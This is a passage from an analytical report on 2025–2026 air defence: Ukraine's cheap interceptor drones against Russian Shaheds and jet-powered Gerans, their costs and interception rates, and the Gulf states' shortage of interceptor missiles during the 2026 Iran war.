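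Manufacturers responded with interceptors that reach 300 kilometres an hour. One of these takes 72 seconds to close a two-kilometre gap with a 200-kilometre-an-hour Shahed from behind, but only 14 seconds from the front. Intercepting from ahead is therefore much easier, but the crew has to know the Shahed's route. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*, a monthly analysis published with Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, notes that a small error in predicting the flight path can make an interceptor drone miss, because the interceptor is not much faster than its target.

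Russia fitted its drones with rear-facing cameras so that they could avoid pursuers. It also put air-to-air missiles on some Gerans to threaten the aircraft hunting them, though RUSI judges the missiles ineffective. Some Gerans dived on their targets at 400 kilometres an hour, leaving interceptors little time.

### The cost of a kill

An interceptor drone can be cheap because its target is slow enough to catch without a rocket motor. Ground radar and a pilot steering by sight guide it, so it doesn't need a missile's seeker. Most models have a 3D-printed plastic body, four small propellers and an explosive charge.

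Published interceptor prices vary by model and date. Manufacturers told Reuters that the cheapest cost less than $1,500. Estimates for the Sting range from about $2,000 in 2025 to $2,300 in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026) gives $3,000 to $5,000 for the types in service at the end of 2025, and says a Shahed can cost more than $100,000. That is well above the CSIS estimate of $35,000 and five times the lowest published figure for a Shahed.

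Reported hit rates for interceptor drones vary more than their prices. Wild Hornets claims a rate of 60 to 90 per cent for its Sting against ordinary Gerans. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the success rate of interceptor missions above 60 per cent, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has given an average of 68 per cent.

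The military's own totals give a much lower success rate. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said that interceptor drones flew 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and brought down more than 1,500 Russian drones. That is about 24 per cent of sorties. The higher rates probably leave out flights like those on Borys's bad night, when the pilots never saw a target. If 68 per cent of actual attacks succeeded, only about one sortie in three led to an attack.

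The lower rate is the better guide to cost. The table gives the cost-exchange ratio if every sortie uses up a drone.

| Price of one interceptor | Cost of one kill | Against a $20,000 Shahed | Against a $35,000 Shahed | Against a $100,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $6,300 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $2,300 | $9,700 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $5,000 | $21,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The defender spends more than the attacker only if its interceptors are expensive and Shaheds cost as little as the lowest estimate. Decoys raise the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's. If a third of the drones shot down are $3,500 decoys and the rest are $35,000 Shaheds, the average target costs $24,500, and the ratio with $2,300 interceptors rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Including radars and crews would raise Ukraine's costs, but including launch sites and crews would raise Russia's.

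One $5 million Patriot PAC-3 missile costs as much as about 2,200 Stings. Borys told Reuters that using even 50 drones against one Shahed would be worth it because of what the Shahed might hit. Fifty Stings cost $115,000.

### Production, crews and share of kills

Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council. Then-defence minister Denys Shmyhal said the armed forces were receiving about 950 a day by December, in a statement cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Shoots down every third drone* (2026). The government reported that 40,000 were made in January 2026.

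The 6,300 sorties flown in February were few compared with production on that scale. Many interceptors probably went to front-line units for use against smaller drones, or into stock. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that interceptors had downed more than 33,000 drones in March 2026, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported as a record. That total covers drones of various types, and Russia launched only about 6,500 long-range drones that month, so most of the 33,000 cannot have been Shaheds.

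Crews seem to have been scarcer than drones. RUSI describes a race to find interceptor pilots, and Zelenskyy called people "the key issue" in reorganising air defence. By April 2026 Ukraine had about 1,000 crews. To save time, some of the best pilots now fly interceptors over the internet from another part of the country, switching between regions as needed. Soldiers on site launch the drones.

The interceptors' share of kills grew quickly:

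- In one raid of about 800 drones in September 2025, they brought down 150.
- At the end of winter 2026 they accounted for 30 per cent of the drones destroyed, Cherevashenko said in an Air Force statement that Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, reported.
- Over Kyiv and its surroundings, the share in February was 70 per cent, according to Syrskyi.
- In April Cherevashenko gave Reuters a national figure of 40 per cent.

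These shares all come from Ukrainian commanders, and the armed forces rarely publish kills by type of weapon. Syrskyi's count allows a rough check, since 1,500 is a third of the approximately 4,500 drones and missiles that Ukraine reported stopping in February.

In April Ukraine stopped about 5,900 long-range drones. If interceptors took 40 per cent, they shot down some 2,300, or two or three per crew. Most crews therefore spend most nights waiting. Shaheds can approach from many directions, so Ukraine has to keep crews along routes that Russia may not use that night. Interceptors are cheap, but covering a large country with radars and pilots costs more.

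### What the interception rate counts

The overall rate covers every weapon Ukraine uses. On some nights jamming neutralises nearly half of the drones Russia launches. An F-16 can shoot down as many as ten in a night, and Syrskyi said helicopters sometimes destroy up to 40 per cent of the drones in their areas. The figures below are for Russia's long-range drones, including decoys.

| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Figures from |
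|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2,629 | 96.6% | Anokhin |
| April 2025 | 2,422 | 84.4% | Anokhin |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | 88.5% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 81.3% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 82.7% | Anokhin |
| March 2026 | 6,463 | 90.3% | Ministry of Defense |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | Welsch |

The 2025 figures come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), a study for the Institute for Science and International Security. The March and May 2026 figures come from *Ukraine's air defense intercepted over 90% of drones in March* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defense, and Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*. All three sources rely on Ukrainian Air Force reports, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures, which Reuters could not verify.

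A drone counts as stopped whether a crew shot it down or a jammer sent it off course. This is reasonable for judging how well Ukraine protects its cities, but it doesn't show how much interceptor drones contributed. Counting decoys can also make the defence look more effective than it is, because few of them are meant to hit anything. In December 2025, 17 per cent of all drones launched got through. If all of those that got through were Shaheds or other strike drones, as Anokhin assumes in a second calculation, 29 per cent of the strike drones launched got through.

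With the same correction, the results for spring 2026 look less impressive, though still better than those of the previous autumn. In April, 722 of 6,583 drones got past the defence, and 65 per cent of the drones launched were Shaheds. The defence therefore stopped between 83 per cent of Shaheds, if no decoys got through, and 89 per cent, if decoys and Shaheds were equally likely to get through.

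Anokhin found that in some raids of several hundred drones only about 5 per cent got through, while 40 to 50 per cent could get through when Russia sent 100 to 200 in a day. Saturating the defence should let a larger share through, but the large raids contained more decoys and often flew deep into Ukraine, which gave the defence hours to engage them, whereas many small raids struck cities near the border after a short flight. The comparison therefore does not show that adding drones to a given raid makes it less effective. Anokhin thinks that the large raids served mainly to exhaust the defence so that missiles could get through.

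Some reports in 2026 credited Ukraine with stopping 95 per cent of Shaheds. The figure began as a target that Fedorov set in February. In May Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, said that only 5 per cent had got through in the latest strike, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception* presented that result as a general rate. The Kyiv Independent also describes a peak of around 95 per cent that spring. The rate came close on the best single days, such as 24 March (94.6 per cent), but no month of 2026 in the table reaches 95 per cent.

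Ukraine's reported success rates also stayed below 95 per cent in late 2026. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives 89 per cent for conventional Shaheds. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports 91 per cent for all drones without jet engines during a week in late November. The October figure appears to leave out decoys, so it may represent better performance than May's 91.5 per cent.

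Ukraine last stopped more than 95 per cent of Russian drones over a whole month in February 2025, before interceptor drones played any real part in the defence. Russia launched 3,904 drones that month, about half as many as in May 2026. Interceptors have since let the defence recover most of its former success rate against about twice as many drones.

The recovery also raised Russia's cost per location struck. In October 2025 Russia launched about 3,060 strike drones, and its drones struck 979 locations. At $35,000 per drone, each location cost about $110,000. In May 2026 its drones struck only 458 locations. If 65 per cent of that month's launches were Shaheds, as in April, each location cost about $370,000.

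Welsch credits interceptor drones and better coordination for the improvement, and the timing fits. The number of drones and missiles stopped each month rose by about 1,400 between February and April. Based on the commanders' percentages, interceptor drones accounted for about 1,000 of that increase, but this estimate is uncertain because the percentages may not count jammed drones.

### Timing and manpower

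An interceptor drone first brought down a Shahed two and a half years or slightly more after the first Shahed appeared over Kyiv. The delay is shorter if counted from the summer of 2024, when Russia began steeply increasing its Shahed launches. Ukraine was using interceptors in large numbers by the end of 2025, a little over a year later.

The delay came partly from a lack of urgency while the older defences, guns and jammers, were stopping 97 per cent of a few thousand drones. Bureaucratic and legal obstacles also slowed production. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XI* describes how a British-Ukrainian project developed the Octopus interceptor in 2024 and planned to mass-produce it from February 2025, but these obstacles delayed it until November. That period included October, the worst month of the year for Ukrainian air defence.

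Russia's attacks clearly caused Ukraine to build interceptors on this scale. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives them as the reason, and the order of events supports this. The technology came largely from drone racing and from the drones both armies used at the front. Russia just as clearly changed its drones in response to Ukraine's defenses. It flew them higher to avoid guns, fitted new antennas to resist jamming, and added speed and rear cameras to counter interceptors. The growth in Russian launches was due more to new factories and a shortage of missiles than to Ukraine's defenses.

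The resulting defence was cheap and worked, but it was not a defensive swarm. Most interceptors need a pilot, which limits how many drones a crew can fight at once. Welsch reports that up to 50 Russian drones may arrive over the Black Sea within 30 seconds. A pilot who needs even three minutes for each chase can attack only one of them in that time, however many interceptors the crew has. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Shahed in June 2026 with 95 per cent of the process automated, but this was still a combat trial.

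## Ukraine: jet-powered drones and the search for faster interceptors, 2025–2026

Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones depended on their targets being slow. In 2025 Russia began fitting jet engines to its Geran drones, and in the summer of 2026 it launched enough jet-powered ones to undo much of what the interceptors had achieved that spring.

### The Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5

The Geran-3 is Russia's version of an Iranian jet drone, the Shahed-238. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in February 2025 that Russia was setting up production, and the first wreckage was found that June, according to *Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Downs Jet-Powered Shahed for the First Time*, from the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi. A Chinese turbojet replaced the earlier piston engine, roughly doubling the cruising speed to 350 kilometres an hour and raising the cruising altitude from 4,000 metres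 to 7,000, according to the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann's *NATO Must Prepare for Russian Missile Swarms* (2026).

Ukrainian intelligence had expected the Geran-3 to fly at 550 to 600 kilometres an hour. It can, but at that speed it burns fuel too quickly to go far, so it cruises at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour and accelerates only on the last part of its route or near known air defences.

The next two models have stronger engines and airframes better suited to high speed, and both can reach about 600 kilometres an hour. The Geran-5 came before the Geran-4. Russia apparently began using it at the start of 2026 and was considering launching it from aircraft to extend its range, according to The War Zone (2026). OSMP, an online catalogue of munitions, lists it as about six metres long, with a 90-kilogram warhead and a range of about 1,000 kilometres, half that of a basic Shahed. Its engine,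 also Chinese, produces about 200 kilograms of thrust, compared with 80 for the Geran-3. The Geran-4 followed in May 2026.

Hoffmann puts the cost of the new jet-powered weapons at $150,000 to $250,000 each, compared with $50,000 for a propeller drone. In *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced* (2026), he classes them as low-cost cruise missiles, a third tier between the slow drones and Russia's expensive missiles. Ukrainian officials usually call them jet-powered Shaheds.

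UNITED24 Media (2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence considers the Geran-4 a response to the success of interceptor drones. The dates fit, as the Geran-4 appeared in the month that Ukraine stopped 91.5 per cent of Russia's long-range drones. But work on the Geran-3 had begun before an interceptor drone first brought down a Shahed. As with MIRV, the attacker was already developing the technology when the defence gave it a reason to build in large numbers.

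### Why a slower interceptor rarely gets a second chance

The fastest interceptors in general use reach 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press report from Kyiv. Even the P1-SUN Jetkiller, built to hunt jet-powered drones, reaches only about 350, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Ukraine's latest interceptor drone is already chasing Russia's fastest Shahed drones*.

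An interceptor closes the gap to its target at the difference between their speeds if it chases the target, and at the sum of their speeds if the two meet head-on. The table gives the time needed to close a two-kilometre gap.

| Target | Interceptor's speed | From behind | Head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 at 200 km/h | 300 km/h | 72 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Geran-3 at 350 km/h | 400 km/h | 144 seconds | 10 seconds |
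| Geran-4 or -5 at 600 km/h | 400 km/h | never | 7 seconds |
| Geran-4 or -5 at 600 km/h | 700 km/h | 72 seconds | 6 seconds |

An interceptor that chases a Geran-3 for 144 seconds flies 16 kilometres. The same interceptor would fall another kilometre behind a Geran-4 every 18 seconds. It would need to fly at 700 kilometres an hour to chase a Geran-4 as easily as the older interceptors chased a Geran-2.

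A slower interceptor can still reach a drone on a straight course, but only if it starts ahead of the drone and close enough to its path. The widest angle that works, measured at the drone between its path and the line to the interceptor, has a sine equal to the interceptor's speed divided by the drone's. For a 400 km/h interceptor and a 600 km/h drone, that angle is 42 degrees on either side of the path, and a crew outside that wedge cannot reach the drone. With the older pairing of a 300 km/h interceptor and a 200 km/h drone, a crew could attack from any direction if the interceptor's battery lasted.

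Height shrinks the wedge further. An interceptor climbing at 50 metres a second needs 80 seconds to reach a Geran-2 at 4,000 metres, and the drone covers about four kilometres in that time. It needs 140 seconds to reach a jet at 7,000 metres, and a jet flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers about 23 kilometres in that time. The crew therefore has to detect the jet much further away and launch while its course is still hard to predict.

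The last seconds are difficult for a human pilot too, who has only one chance to hit the jet before it is gone. At a closing speed of 1,000 kilometres an hour, a delay of a fifth of a second in the video link puts the target 56 metres nearer than it looks.

Gun crews also struggle against jet-powered drones, which can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. For that article, Associated Press reporters spent a night near Kyiv with a unit armed with heavy machine guns. The commander could track the drones on a tablet, but they repeatedly passed out of reach before anyone could aim.

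On the night of 30 November 2025, Ukrainian crews used Sting interceptor drones to shoot down several jet-powered Geran-3s, the first such kills on record. The Stings could catch them because a cruising Geran-3 flies at about the same speed as an interceptor. The kills were good evidence that interceptor drones could stop small numbers of Geran-3s, but a poor guide to how they would perform against the Geran-4.

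### Launches and interceptions

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Rozouvan (2026) reported for Janes, in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, that by August jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some raids, though propeller drones were still more numerous overall. By Zelenskyy's count, Russia launched 2,730 jet-powered drones in September and Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of them.

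The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered drones shot down. The Armed Forces of Ukraine give a 66 per cent interception rate for the month, which implies about 4,070 launches. Vivdych reported that 255 jet-powered drones got through in one week of late November, when Ukraine stopped 77 per cent, which implies about 1,100 launches.

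| Period | Jets launched | Share stopped | Jets not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October 2026 | about 4,070 | 66% | about 1,390 |
| Late November 2026, as a monthly rate | about 4,700 | 77% | about 1,100 |

More jet-powered drones got through in October than in September, although the defence had improved, because launches rose by half. At September's interception rate, about 1,830 would have got through in October. Over two months, the interception rate rose from 55 to 77 per cent, but the number getting through fell by only a tenth. These figures are an upper limit on successful strikes, because some drones that get through don't hit anything.

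Interception rates in individual raids were often well above or below the average. On 30 September the Air Force reported stopping a record 84 per cent of the jets, 146 of them in one daytime raid, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) from the Ukrainian news outlet NV. The average for September was 55 per cent. The Geran-4 was probably harder to stop than the jets as a whole. Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (2026) gives a rate for it below October's 66 per cent for all jets.

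On 6 December General Mykhailo Drapatyi, who had succeeded Syrskyi as commander-in-chief, said that Ukraine could stop at least 80 per cent of jet-powered drones (Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). That figure may be slightly high. In the week to 4 December Ukraine stopped about 82 per cent of some 1,750 drones of all types, according to Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. If the mix of drones and the success rate against slow ones were the same as the week before, Ukraine stopped about 76 per cent of the jets. Drapatyi also gave a rate of 95 to 100 per cent for ordinary Shaheds, above the 89 to 91 per cent in the military's own autumn reports.

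Drapatyi called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation". Fenbert writes that, according to the United Nations, 95 per cent more Ukrainian civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025, and 2026 had become the deadliest year for civilians since 2022. Ballistic missiles also contributed to the deaths, because Ukraine was short of the Patriot missiles that could stop them. The drones hit power stations, railways, post offices, shopping centres and grain exports, and disrupted Kyiv's food supplies.

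The jets may also have made Russia's missiles more useful. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, argued that the jets partly freed Russia to concentrate its missiles on fewer targets (cited in Vivdych, 2026, *Fewer targets, more waves*). The institute expected the same pattern in the winter campaign against Ukraine's energy supply.

It is less clear whether Russia saved money. If a jet costs $200,000, the middle of Hoffmann's range, Russia spent about $440,000 for each one that got through in September. At a 90 per cent interception rate, it spends $500,000 on $50,000 propeller drones for each one that gets through, so the two types cost about the same. By late November the figure for jets had risen to about $870,000. The Geran-5's larger warhead offsets some of the extra cost, and jets reach targets before the defence can bring up more crews. Russia also gains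 by mixing the types, because the defender has to split its radars and crews between them.

### Fighters, faster interceptors and rewards

Ukraine's quickest remedy was to use the fighter aircraft it already had. An F-16 can outrun any Geran, and Drapatyi credits F-16s with 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones shot down. At late November's pace, that would be about 340 drones a week. Even at one missile per drone, the F-16s would use more than a thousand missiles in a few weeks. Drapatyi said that the F-16s and the older Soviet-designed MiGs were short of air-to-air missiles.

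Among other existing weapons, Hoffmann lists the Gepard and Skynex guns and the IRIS-T and NASAMS missile systems as able to stop jet-powered drones, but says Ukraine has too few of them or that each shot costs far too much.

The cheaper solution was a faster interceptor drone. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs*, reported that at least two Ukrainian companies were testing jet-powered interceptors in early June 2026, and that one of these drones had already shot down a propeller-driven Geran. By September about twenty firms were developing faster interceptors, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Twenty Ukrainian firms are racing to catch Russia's jet-powered Shaheds*. One of them, Firebolt Engineering, had its jet-powered Griffen flying with two Air Force units.

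Adamowski (2026), in *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*, describes two other approaches. General Cherry was adding a booster to its Bullet interceptor to reach 450 kilometres an hour, which meant changing the frame and using more heat-resistant materials. Grim Tech aimed for a jet that flies at 500 to 700 kilometres an hour. Only the top of Grim Tech's range would be fast enough to chase a Geran-4 comfortably.

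The best documented of the new interceptors is the Sting S, a faster version of Wild Hornets' Sting. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, reported that by late September Ukrainian units testing it in combat had shot down several Geran-5s and about ten Geran-4s. Operators flew many of these missions from hundreds of kilometres away. In October the company told NV that it planned mass production within a month of finishing its tests (*Wild Hornets' Sting S hits jet-powered Gerans as company plans mass production*, 2026). On 4 December RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that the first stage of combat trials was over and production had started.

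The trials show that such interceptions are possible, but the success rate cannot be calculated from the reports because they leave out how many Sting S drones missed.

Jet-powered interceptors need small turbojets, which are scarce. Hoffmann says that too few European and American suppliers make them, and that Western cruise missiles already required more than those suppliers could deliver. Ukrainian units have also used the Bars, a small jet-powered cruise missile, as an interceptor, but it needs the same kind of engine. Electric interceptors avoid this shortage, but their batteries overheat at high speed, so one new model has a cooling system.

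Jet-powered drones leave an interceptor's pilot so little time that manufacturers are training artificial intelligence to help guide the chase. A jet's very hot exhaust also makes it a better target. Ihor Fedirko, head of the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, told Janes that interceptors faster than 350 kilometres an hour often home in on the Geran's engine with infrared sensors. Both methods steer one interceptor to one target, whereas a defensive swarm would divide targets among a group of interceptors.

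Remote piloting depends on fast, reliable communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services exposed this dependence in October.

Ukrainian units earn points for the targets they destroy, and the government offered five times as many for a jet-powered drone. This gives crews a reason to choose the harder target over an easier one when both are in range, but it doesn't make their interceptors faster.

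Defenders can spend more on an interceptor when its target is more expensive. If one sortie in four succeeds, as with Ukraine's older interceptors in February 2026, an interceptor for a $200,000 jet-powered drone can cost up to $50,000 before the defender spends more than the attacker. Against a $35,000 Shahed, the limit is $8,750. BlueBird Tech, another Ukrainian company, told Defense News that its planned jet interceptor had to cost less than its target as a basic design requirement. The firms have published too little about prices to show whether they will meet these limits.

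### Rapid iteration and the missed warnings

Western officers and officials often praise Ukraine for *rapid iteration*, which means putting a cheap weapon into service early and improving it in small steps as the enemy changes. RUSI argues that jet-powered drones exposed the limits of this approach. Ukrainian firms had concentrated on slightly improving the same kind of interceptor, while Russia was preparing a weapon that would need a different kind. In early 2025, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms saw that Russia was about to jump several steps ahead, but nobody acted on their warnings.

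Small steps can lead to this result even when each one is sensible. Raising an interceptor's speed from 200 to 300 kilometres an hour restored Ukraine's advantage over an improved Geran-2, and raising it to 400 gave Ukraine some chance against a cruising Geran-3. Intercepting a target flying at 600 requires new engines, materials and sensors at once. RUSI concludes that a country's ability to make such a jump quickly depends on engineering skills built up over years.

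CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026), a brief by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera, also credits Russia's progress to rapid iteration, with changes made in weeks rather than years. Two Russian factories, at Alabuga and Izhevsk, developed their own versions of the drone in parallel. In November 2023 a Geran from Alabuga flew with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. Engineers tried such improvisations in combat and kept those that worked.

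The two accounts describe different parts of the drone. Russia could change a modem or an antenna in weeks, but the engine took much longer. Seventeen months passed between the February 2025 intelligence report and the first month with more than a thousand jet launches. RUSI is therefore right about the jets, but its emphasis on home-grown engineering fits Russia less well. Analysts have traced engines from both the Geran-3 and the Geran-5 to one Chinese company, Telefly. Russia relied on a long-term plan and a willing supplier instead of its own engine industry.

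Harasym and colleagues also blame Ukraine's leaders. Their chart of weekly launches and interceptions shows the gap widening from June 2026, and they write that the political and military leadership failed to foresee the jets. The chart is good evidence that the defence was unprepared, but it doesn't by itself prove that anyone ignored a warning. The earlier warning signs support the charge better. Ukraine's intelligence service had reported the plan in February 2025, crews had been finding wreckage since June 2025, and the Geran-5 was in use by early 2026. On 4 June 2026, a month before the surge, Syrskyi said publicly that Russia planned for half of its long-range attack drones to be jets.

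In their defence, Ukraine's leaders had more urgent problems. In October 2025, the worst month of that year, nearly all the drones that got through had propellers. Moving money and engineers to jet interceptors then would have left less for the crews who brought the interception rate back up the following spring. But ordering prototypes and engines early would have cost little by comparison. Wild Hornets began producing the Sting S less than three months after the interceptor's first reported kills in late September, so starting a year earlier could have put such an interceptor into service before the summer.

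The autumn recovery is a partial test of RUSI's argument. If Ukraine had lacked the means to respond, the interception rate should have stayed near 55 per cent, but it rose by more than 20 points in about two months. Improvisation clearly helped. For example, crews use electronic warfare and AI to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors where interceptors have a better chance. But the largest known contribution came from F-16s, which needed years of diplomacy and pilot training. Ukraine has not published the share of jet-powered drone kills made by interceptor drones, and the Sting S was still in trials until December. The recovery so far has come more from expensive, long-prepared weapons than from quick iteration, which fits RUSI's view better than the percentages alone would indicate.

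### Who was ahead in December 2026

Russia gained the lead in the summer of 2026 and still held part of it in December. In May, about 640 Russian drones of all types got past the defence. In October, about 1,600 Shahed-type drones did so, not counting decoys. In late November, the monthly rate for all types was about 1,400, more than twice May's figure, and the following week brought no clear improvement. The number had not returned to its spring level, as it would have if the defence had merely lagged and then caught up.

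The lag was shorter than in the previous round. Ukraine needed about two and a half years to shoot down its first propeller-driven Shahed with an interceptor drone, while Sting S production began about seven months after the Geran-4 appeared. Large-scale use will take longer. Manufacturers told the Associated Press at the start of October that building enough new interceptors and training the pilots could take up to six months, which would be the end of March 2027.

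Russia may have changed weapons again by then. In mid-September Serhii Beskrestnov, who had become a presidential adviser, said that Ukraine had about six months to prepare for a Russian shift to small, fast cruise missiles, according to NV's *Russia bets on cheap, fast cruise missiles, expert warns* (2026). In October Ukraine shot down 143 Banderols, a missile of this type.

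## The Iran war of 2026 and the shortage of interceptor missiles

Interceptor drones are far too slow to stop ballistic missiles, so defenders rely on interceptor missiles such as the Patriot and THAAD. In three rounds of fighting with Iran between 2024 and 2026, American crews fired them much faster than factories could make new missiles.

In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, whose military said that it and its allies stopped 99 per cent of them. American ships fired between four and seven SM-3s, which destroy ballistic missiles in space. *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 CSIS study by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, describes this as the SM-3's first use in combat. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American crews fired about 80 SM-3s and more than 150 THAAD interceptors. Lockheed Martin could make 96 THAAD interceptors a year, so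 the crews fired more than a year and a half's output.

### What Iran launched at the Gulf states

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Iran retaliated mainly against the Arab states across the Gulf, where the United States has large bases.

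CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, by Kateryna Bondar, counts about 3,000 drones and missiles reported by Gulf governments between 1 and 8 March, of which 71 per cent were drones. The total includes all detected weapons, whether or not defences stopped them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) faced more than half of them, with 1,422 drones and 246 missiles. Drones also made up about 85 per cent of the weapons launched at Saudi Arabia, but missiles made up about half of those launched at Kuwait and two-thirds of those launched at Qatar. Bondar infers that Iran used drones for cheap, steady pressure and kept missiles for targets such as military bases, where speed and certainty mattered more.

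Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, 40 per cent of the eight-day total. After that it launched between 190 and 392 weapons a day. Cancian and Park give a higher count of more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles for the first four days of the war, probably because they start on 28 February and include launches at Israel. They write that after a week drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile launches by 90 per cent. Bondar interprets the pattern as a plan to saturate the defences with a first wave and then wear them down with smaller raids. But American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, so Iran may also have had fewer launchers left than it intended.

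These were mass attacks rather than swarms, and most of the drones belonged to the Shahed family. On 3 March the UAE displayed wreckage of three models, including the jet-powered Shahed-238, which Russia developed into the Geran-3. Serial numbers on other debris suggest that Iran also used a Geran-2 from the Russian factory at Izhevsk, fitted with a Russian navigation system that resists jamming. If so, an improvement Russia made to defeat Ukrainian jammers was used in a second war.

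Most of the attacks failed. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes interception rates as "high—though not perfect". The weapons that got through killed or injured people and badly damaged some bases, but did not reduce American operations. Kuwaiti crews also mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemy aircraft and shot them down.

### Stopping the drones

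News reports on the war often compared a Shahed with a Patriot missile. Korte (2026), writing for the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, gives about $50,000 for the drone and $4 million for the missile, a cost-exchange ratio of 80. But American crews rarely fired Patriots at drones, though CSIS thinks the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. The defenders mostly used air-to-air missiles and guns mounted on helicopters and other aircraft. The table compares the prices of some of these weapons with the $35,000 estimate for a Shahed. The figures are based on one missile per drone, or four sorties by interceptor drones, as Ukraine needed in February 2026.

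| Weapon | Cost of stopping one drone | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3.9 million | 111 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $8,000–16,000 | 0.2–0.5 |

Cancian and Park accept that firing a $1 million missile is better than letting a drone through, but they don't consider it a long-term solution. The United States already had cheaper weapons, though too few of them. The APKWS is an old helicopter rocket with a laser seeker added, the Coyote and the Roadrunner are interceptor drones, and the C-RAM is a radar-controlled gun that protects a single site. The Pentagon had begun work on counter-drone weapons about a decade earlier but sped up only after seeing the war in Ukraine. This supports Russell's side of the Slaughterbots dispute on one point, because a known countermeasure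 is of little use if governments have not bought enough of it.

In the campaign against the Houthis, the US Navy at first fired hundreds of expensive Standard Missiles, the family that includes the SM-3. It needed fewer as crews became better at using cheaper weapons, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*.

Bondar wants the US military to copy Ukraine and make interceptor drones, at $2,000 to $4,000 each, the first layer of its defence. She stresses that the drones are not enough without trained crews, shared radar data and radio links that survive jamming, which took Ukraine years to develop. The loss of three F-15Es shows how easily a well-armed defence can misidentify aircraft in a crowded sky. Bondar also recommends artificial intelligence that would let interceptors divide targets among themselves, making them a defensive swarm. American forces did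 not have such a weapon ready for this war.

The United States also copied Iran's Shahed attack drone. Its version, LUCAS, costs $35,000 and carries a 40-pound warhead about 500 miles. American forces used some against Iran, but too few to match Iran's salvos.

### Stopping the ballistic missiles

Defenders had no cheaper weapon to use against ballistic missiles. Cancian and Park write that there are "no good alternatives" to Patriot and THAAD, which Gulf states and American forces fire from the ground. A Patriot protects a fairly small area, while THAAD reaches further and higher. Ships with Standard Missiles could have helped, but most were too far away. Park reports in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that no American warship with these missiles operated inside the Gulf before the April ceasefire.

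The size of American stockpiles is secret, so CSIS estimates it. Cancian and Park use budget documents to add up the missiles the armed forces received over 20 years. They then subtract 5 per cent for training and tests, the missiles fired in earlier campaigns, and those sent to Ukraine from American stocks. For the Iran war, they combine Pentagon and Gulf figures with the number of units in the region. *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reports that an American official told ABC News the results roughly matched estimates of actual use.

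Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduces the April figures for Patriot. The THAAD figures come from *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Korte reports the July estimates.

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stock before the war | 2,330 | 452 |
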